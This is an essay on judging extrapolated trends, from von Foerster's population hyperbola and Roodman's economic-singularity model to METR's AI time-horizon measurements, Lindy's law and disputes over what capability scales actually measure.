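Javier Birchenall revisited the paper in *Science* in 2026, and the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says Birchenall credits the paper with an innovative model and with successful predictions before the final failure, but misses the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that induction from past data fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves, and that humanity should limit its own growth before finite resources limited it.

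The paper clearly makes the second point, but the first, a warning against induction, is hard to find in it. The paper relies on induction when it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, because it has done so for a hundred.

Von Foerster's papers do not settle the matter either. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster always defended the *Science* article as serious, then never wrote about human demography again. He once sent the journal a withering reply to a critical letter, and had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

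The subtitle probably gives the fairest reading, because it makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. That conditional statement is true of the fitted curve, but growth did not continue that way. Rocha's lesson about self-regulation is a good one, whoever drew it first, but the population case supports only part of it. People did change their behaviour in a way that no fit to past data predicted. But if Modis is right about living standards, they weren't reacting to the danger of overcrowding, and a runaway trend in something else might not slow in a similar way.

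### World output and the year 2047

The same family of curves appears in forecasts of an economic singularity. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a power law, the general form of von Foerster's hyperbola, to gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The curve follows the data very closely. To allow for shocks such as the Black Death, Roodman then added randomness to the model and simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10⁶⁹ under the model.

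Roodman describes his result as a paradox, in which good models of the past predict an impossible future of infinite output. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might explode or collapse. He also states that his ranges leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, which was the uncertainty that mattered for the 1960 population forecast.

Roodman explains the mechanism better than von Foerster did. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input where the first added one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.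 Standard growth models don't produce this explosion because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, for reasons outside the model. Roodman finds that assumption implausible, because richer societies spend more on research.

Labour is the weakest part of Roodman's loop. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries grow richer, to explain why thousands of years of acceleration gave way to about 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. Before the transition, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas take more and more effort to find, the population has to keep growing exponentially to keep the economy growing exponentially. The demographic transition, which ruined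 von Foerster's forecast, therefore also removes a link from Roodman's loop, unless AI can do the work of the missing people.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to output up to 1700 and simulating the economy forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the test for other dates. If the model were right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and all four data points since 1990 were low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier history, and recent growth has been slower. These results count against treating 2047 as a forecast.

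His power-law curve can be tested before 2047. It reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, while actual output in 2019 was 74 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). To get there, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 11 per cent a year from 2019, compared with less than 4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) again gets a median of 2047. He presents it as an "outside view", a base rate from history, and contrasts it with the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. The comparison is useful, but base rates normally come from many cases, and this one comes from a single world economy.

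In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues from the population case that anyone who predicts a singularity has to show both that growth is accelerating now and that it will stay fast while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. This demand is fair, but it doesn't establish that growth will soon level off. Roodman observes that earlier slowdowns in history ended in new bursts of innovation.

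### Kurzweil's milestones

People can at least try to count population and output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the big bang to the Internet and showed that the gaps between them have been shrinking. The data came from Modis, who objected strongly to Kurzweil's interpretation.

Modis had collected lists of turning points from specialists in different fields and grouped their 302 events into 28 milestones. He acknowledges that one list consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complains that Kurzweil averaged 13 of the lists, counted the average as another list, and claimed 15 independent sources.

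A deeper problem is that the choice of events may create the curve. People know more about recent events than about remote ones, and Modis suggests that this alone could explain the pattern. When an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. Counting from 2000, his oldest milestone is 15.5 billion years back and his newest is five years back, so on average each milestone is about 2.2 times as far in the past as the next. Someone who remembered fewer events the further back they looked could easily produce the same spacing. Such a list always seems to converge on the date it was compiled, so one compiled in 1900 would have pointed to a singularity around 1900.

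He offers this as devil's advocate, and it cannot explain all the evidence of acceleration. World population grew at an increasing rate until 1968, and population counts don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is significant. But his argument does mean that the milestone chart adds almost no independent evidence of acceleration.

The chart is also a poor basis for forecasts. Modis fitted the amount of change per milestone with an exponential, in which each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the last and comes after about half the wait. Because the waits keep halving, a curve that is exponential in milestones is hyperbolic in years. The exponential put the next milestones after the Internet in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. It predicted that by 2022 a milestone at least as important as the invention of agriculture would occur every six days, and that change would become infinite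 within a year. A logistic curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033.

Modis prefers the logistic version because he holds that all natural growth follows S-curves. His own forecasts give reason for caution about that too. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent, and it has gone far beyond that. When he fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century data on world population, he got a ceiling of 9 billion. When he used data since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1,750 billion, nearly 200 times as high. Even if a curve must bend somewhere, it is hard to predict where, and fitting sigmoids to AI progress runs into the same difficulty.

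### Four checks for a fitted curve

Anyone presented with an extrapolation can put it through the following checks, which need little mathematics.

1. Hold back the most recent data, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with what happened. This can go well. In the late 1980s, when others feared unlimited spread, Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 and got a ceiling of 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The data up to 1995 followed it closely. Compare growth rates as well as totals, since they show a change sooner.
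2. Ask for the error on the date, then fit a second plausible curve to the same data. If the date moves by more than the stated error, the larger figure is the more honest one.
3. Ask what mechanism makes the curve, and check each link with separate evidence. A high R² is no substitute. Modis points out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, though either would be a terrible description of the other.
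4. Ask what would stop the growth, and which measurement would show it first. For AIDS deaths it was effective medication, which pushed them below Modis's ceiling after 1995. For population it was the number of children per family, which a demographer could have watched from the 1960s onwards without knowing anything about hyperbolas.

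## Judging how long a trend will last: the length of tasks AI can do

The standard objection to the continuity premise is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, because nothing can keep doubling for ever in a finite world. This counts against a particular forecast only if the curve bends before it reaches the level the forecaster cares about. In AI research, people have publicly bet both for and against continued growth in the *time horizon* of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

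### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits this pattern with the curve

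p = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task for a human, β measures how sharply success falls off with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has a two-thirds chance on a half-hour task, one third on a two-hour task and one fifth on a four-hour task.

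The horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Each tenfold increase in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

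METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where exponential growth is a straight line. In March 2025 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

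### Twenty months of extrapolation

Suppose someone had started from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and extrapolated twenty months ahead, to November 2026. A doubling every seven months gives 2.9 doublings and a horizon of about 7 hours. The newest models of the time suggested a doubling every four months, which gives five doublings and a horizon of 32 hours.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They showed horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The faster extrapolation was nearly right, and the slower one was too low by a factor of almost four.

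METR changed the tasks along the way, which complicates the comparison. It had to, because a model that succeeds at nearly everything in a test has no measurable horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a first change in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. As a result of the change, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, which makes the trend line steeper. The November update then added tasks far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones that call for judgment, on which models do worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

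The table shows how much the choice of tasks and starting year matters. The doubling times are METR's, from January 2026, and the last two columns apply each one to a starting task length of one hour over 20 months.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One hour becomes (old tasks) | One hour becomes (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 9 hours | 9 hours |
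| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 48 hours | about 115 hours |

Nobody could have used most of these rates in March 2025, since METR calculated them partly from later models. They do show that "extrapolate the exponential" is not one forecast. Depending on the years and tasks someone picks, it can mean 9 hours or 115. (The first row gives 9 hours and not 7 because METR rounds 196 days up to seven months.)

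Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. Errors in Moravec's estimates of the brain had similarly little effect on his dates. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

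Mixing numbers from different task sets can produce a false bend in the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. A rise from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, twice METR's own figure. But the 95 per cent interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27-hour estimate came from harder tasks.

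### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, looked for a bend in the data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

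A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The fitted curve reaches that point around June 2025, when new models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so it must level off somewhere between three and four hours.

The sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. Most of this advantage comes from how the error is measured. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise the error in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds, so a tenfold error there barely affects the total, and the fit depends almost entirely on the handful of models from 2025. The sigmoid also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. Ge and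 colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

Their second model has a mechanism behind it. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

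horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid. A fit to the models' successes and failures on the tasks put the base sigmoid's turning point at 21 November 2024. The reasoning sigmoid was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the turning point of the single sigmoid. On this account, base models were running out of improvements when reasoning arrived, and the two overlapping S-curves looked like one exponential. Growth will then stop unless somebody makes another breakthrough of the same size.

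The researchers also prove that if several sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together, the product grows exponentially until the first turning point, by a steadily smaller percentage between the first and the last, and hardly at all after that. This pattern fits METR's series poorly, because the doubling times in that series have been getting shorter. The model they fitted is more flexible than the one in the theorem. It counts reasoning only for AI models that have it, so its growth can speed up when reasoning arrives.

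Later models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid. METR had already published an estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, but the paper's data left it out. The estimate was 289 minutes on the old tasks, well above the ceiling, though it was very uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling with a horizon of 12 hours. That figure came from the new tasks, which give higher horizons for recent models, but even if the ceiling rises by 55 per cent, METR's largest upward revision, it is only a little over five hours.

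The two-component model should be judged separately because it allowed growth to continue into 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about five hours. The reasoning component is half grown at its turning point, so it could at most double after that. This puts the ceiling near ten hours, unless the base component still had much growth left. The 27-hour horizon in November, on harder tasks, is well above that ceiling.

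Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Their numbers turned out to be wrong, but they were right that a good fit to past horizons doesn't establish what future horizons will be, and their own fit is an example of this.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

METR's researchers leave sigmoids out for different reasons. They write that a logistic curve fits poorly because the growth shows no sign of slowing, and that tiny differences in early data produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason is better, because sigmoids with very different ceilings all fit data from before growth slows.

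Let *E* be the value an exponential would have reached, and *K* the ceiling. The sigmoid that starts out along this exponential has the value

*h* = *E* ÷ (1 + *E* ÷ *K*).

If the time horizon *h* follows a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, it falls short of the early exponential by the fraction *h* ÷ *K*. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is only 10 per cent. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, or about a factor of two each way. A single measurement this rough could not reveal the slowdown until the horizon had reached half its ceiling, when the question of how long the trend will last would be almost settled. Combining many measurements helps only if their errors are independent, which they are not when all the measurements rest on the same few long tasks.

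The next table compares an exponential that starts at one hour today and doubles every four months with three sigmoids that follow it at first, then level off at 10, 100 and 1,000 hours.

| | Ceiling 10 hours | Ceiling 100 hours | Ceiling 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| In 20 months | 7.6 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| In 40 months | 9.9 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

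Today's values are within 10 per cent of one another, but in 40 months the highest is a hundred times the lowest. The data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, the number most needed by someone who expects an S-curve. Knowing the ceiling from another source helps a lot. An epidemiologist knows that an infection cannot reach more people than there are in the population, and can draw the S-curve from the first weeks of an outbreak. Nobody has a comparable figure for the longest task an AI model could do.

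### Candidate curves and dated forecasts

Holding back recent data, the first check for a fitted curve, also works on AI progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which compared eight curves on four measures of ability: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its predictions were from the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process up to the present.

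On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the coding index, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts and no tools on that benchmark, a setting developers have not trained them for, but it also has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

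These results support half of what Ge and colleagues proposed, that reasoning was a distinct technology with its own trend. The test could not show whether that trend is about to level off, because none of the eight candidate curves was a sigmoid. They ranged from steady growth to a hyperbola. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the winning two-line fit on at least one measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for a kind of model that did not exist yet.

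Dated forecasts are a stricter test because forecasters cannot adjust them afterwards. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted from METR's series that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. GPT-5, then the leading model, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the forecast required 1.8 doublings in about eleven months, or one every six months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's measure in February 2026, months earlier than he predicted. The forecast did less well as a claim about dependable work. Cotra reports that of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

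In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative. She no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The figure reported in November was 27 hours, very close to the January forecast she had given up, though the harder tasks may have kept it down.

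Forecasts can also be too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied eight-hour horizons by August, when GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate would have been more accurate than predicting either the sigmoid or the rapid jump.

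### Lindy's law

In these cases exponential trends outlasted predictions of their end, but the cases don't show how much longer the current trend will last. In May 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander proposed a general answer in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential ends, but complains that people who say so tend to place the end at the time they are writing. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. He ranks the February sigmoid paper first in his list of such mistakes.

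The list is one-sided because he chose cases in which the trend lasted longer than forecast. It leaves out trends that ended sooner than forecast, such as that of world population after 1960. He does describe one trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which levelled off once ramjets reached their limit and nobody would pay for a successor.

According to Alexander, the best way to tell when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. When that isn't possible, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to erupt within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous wait.

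The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published similar reasoning in *Nature* in 1993. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit came at a random point in the Wall's life, there was a 50 per cent chance that he was there during the middle half of that life. In that case, the Wall would stand for between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or another 2.7 to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

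The mathematics takes a few lines. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years and will last *T* years in total. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction already over, *a* ÷ *T*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *d* years if *T* is less than *a* + *d*, which means that the fraction already over is more than *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*). The chance of that is

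1 − *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*) = *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*).

This gives a chance of about one in 900 million for the first geyser in the next hour, and 60 ÷ 70, or 86 per cent, for the second. When *d* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The average remaining life is infinite under this formula, because a small share of trends last enormously long, so Alexander's phrase "on average" does not fit the formula.

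Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent, though this figure depends on the starting date chosen.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
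| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander's wording best fits the last row. He applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change, an acceleration, with the arrival of reasoning models. On this reading, 54 per cent is the chance of any new change of pace, including another acceleration, not the chance that progress levels off.

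The same formula gives the chance that the trend will break before AI can do tasks of a given length. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above METR's figure of 27 hours. At the November pace, those doublings would take nine and a half months. The chance that the trend breaks before then is about 9 per cent if it began in 2019 and 26 per cent if it began in September 2024. To reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the trend must hold for 22 months, and the chances of a break rise to 19 and 46 per cent.

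Lindy's law therefore favours short extrapolations and gives no support to a forecast that needs a trend to continue for many times its present age. A seven-year trend has only a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 70 years. Kurzweil's curve did better because it was older. In 2001 he had 91 years of data on computing prices and extended the trend by 48 years, to 2049, and the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of a break in that time. Bostrom's argument avoids the problem of long extrapolation only because it doesn't need the trend to be unbroken.

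### Whether the present is a random moment

The whole derivation depends on the assumption that the present is a random point in the trend's duration. The simulation argument depends on a related assumption, that you are a random draw from all observers like you.

One objection to Gott's rule is that a thing's age often shows how far through its life it is. The physicist Carlton Caves used dogs as his example. The rule gives a ten-year-old dog an even chance of reaching twenty, but anyone who knows dogs would bet against it. The derivation assumes that someone observes the process at a random moment and has no idea beforehand whether it takes days or centuries, so that a life of 1 to 10 years seems as likely as one of 10 to 100. Alexander accepts this limit, since he recommends the rule only for true ignorance. But nobody is that ignorant about AI, because the quantities and prices of chips,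 electricity and investors' money are known. A forecaster who relies on the 22 per cent figure instead ignores that evidence.

People also ask about a trend when it has become impressive, and far more of them ask as it grows, so they don't ask at random moments. Suppose that the number of people asking doubles every year until the trend ends. Then half of all the people who ever ask do so in the final year, and three quarters in the final two years. For a person picked at random from this group, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 75 per cent, however old the trend is. Counting moments instead of people gives 22 per cent, and nothing in the data on AI favours that method.

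Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level must either offer a model of the mechanism or explain why they reject Lindy's law. The objections to assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its lifetime are a fair reason to reject the law, though they don't show when the trend will end. They also apply to anyone who uses the law to show that the trend will continue.

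Predicting when a trend will slow requires a mechanism, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, proposes one. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error on tasks with a score, took up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of the computing, developers can increase it fiftyfold just by shifting resources, but once it reaches 50 per cent they can only double it that way. After that, it can grow no faster than their total computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not yet shown up in the doubling time.

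## Checking what a capability curve measures

A forecast can fail even when its curve continues as predicted, because the curve may not measure what the conclusion is about. METR's graph of time horizons shows success at software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often share it online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That is a much broader claim. Since Vinge and Kurzweil, the singularity argument has had a similar gap between its conclusion, which is about intelligence, and its longest data series, which are about hardware.

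### Does intelligence keep up with hardware?

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. Anyone who believes it has to define the kind of intelligence that grew so much and explain why more of it should bring proportionately more ability to design intelligent machines. If intelligence lags behind hardware, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows faster than exponentially.

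His evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. More computing explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields, but linear gains in performance required exponential increases in computing.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go usually use the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is *d* points ahead, its odds of winning are 10^(*d*/400) to 1, ignoring draws. Suppose a program improves by 200 points at a time and keeps playing an opponent who was its equal at the start.

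| Rating gained | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially, and the share of games won levels off. If Thompson and colleagues had plotted the odds of winning, they would have found that exponential growth in computing power produced exponential gains.

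Percentages can also mislead critics of exponential forecasts. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) examines exponential curves that the management professor Ethan Mollick fitted to benchmark scores. One was for GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days and was due to pass 100 per cent in late April 2026, so that by summer AI would have been beating the experts "110% of the time". The essay is right that such a curve must fail, but it doesn't follow that AI itself is improving along an S-curve, as the essay concludes, because the 100 per cent limit is a property of the test. In the table above, the share of games won flattens while the rating keeps climbing steadily.

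So the choice of scale weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't help Chalmers. His proportionality thesis is about proportionate increases in intelligence, and "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Elo doesn't have one, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the percentage differences between players without changing any predicted results.

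Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to supply a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had produced a plausible one. METR published such a measure ten months later. Its time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, and has risen exponentially for years. This meets the challenge as stated, but leaves open whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent in any useful sense.

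### One set of models, two graphs

Epoch AI's main measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises in something close to a straight line. It combines results from about 50 benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the logistic curve. If α is 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 per cent is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch AI then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores at once.

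Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Over much the same period, the longest time horizons were doubling every few months.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best public result, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 174 | 24 points |
| Time horizon | 2.3 hours | 27 hours | 12-fold |
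| Time horizon, in doublings from one minute | 7.1 | 10.7 | 3.6 doublings |

The comparison is rough, since METR used harder tasks in 2026. Still, the first row alone suggests steady progress, while the second alone suggests an explosion. The last row contains the same data as the second but rises gently, like the index. The index's 16 per cent increase is also uninformative because its zero is arbitrary; Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7.

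Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither graph has a natural unit of intelligence on its vertical axis. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 30°C to 31°C, but nobody has shown that equal steps on an AI scale are equal increases in intelligence. The steps in Epoch AI's index come from the logistic curve, which is a convention. Other curves could fit the benchmarks about as well but space the models differently.

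Lewis also objects to time horizons. Each additional 6 per cent of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to roughly one more doubling of its horizon. The share solved therefore rises in a fairly straight line, and the exponential appears when METR converts that share into human working time. Lewis thinks this is due to human psychology, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a problem gets harder for that person. An adult recalls 7 × 8 at once but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in an afternoon, yet few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as intelligent.

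Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about twelve. Lewis also points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this single step would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This is a strong reason not to equate time horizon with intelligence. As Lewis accepts, it is a weaker objection to using the horizon to measure usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

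The same problem affects the acceleration that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. The acceleration appeared in both the index and time horizons, but Lewis suspects that the two measures share a flaw. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that the new models excel at. METR's tasks have a similar join between very short, easy tasks and long ones. Long tasks magnify small improvements. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, its chance of completing 100 steps in a row rises from 37 to 61 per cent.

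Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and the new training methods could also have caused a real acceleration. Epoch AI also cautions that the measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Other abilities may not have sped up at all.

Nguyen and Fithian reached a related result by estimating each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved estimates of the horizon were. METR's graph may therefore be tracking a general ability score expressed in hours. The two also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI could change on longer tasks. It is already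 weak in some other fields. Researchers who applied the time-horizon method to video understanding found that the time a person needed barely predicted whether the AI would succeed.

Some claims hold however the capability axis is stretched or squeezed, such as those about which of two models is better or when AI first does a particular task. These claims don't depend on a unit of capability, so a forecaster can avoid the dispute over the axis by naming a task and asking when a machine will do it.

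### Dreyfus and the first step

Choosing the task is then the hard part, because success at one task may not bring success at another any closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) made this objection in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step towards the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared early AI research to a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. A graph of the monkey's height would accurately show it getting closer to the moon, but extrapolating the graph would fail because the tree ends.

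Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think human-level AI was possible or that researchers were making progress towards it. His logic holds, but later events make his conclusion very hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

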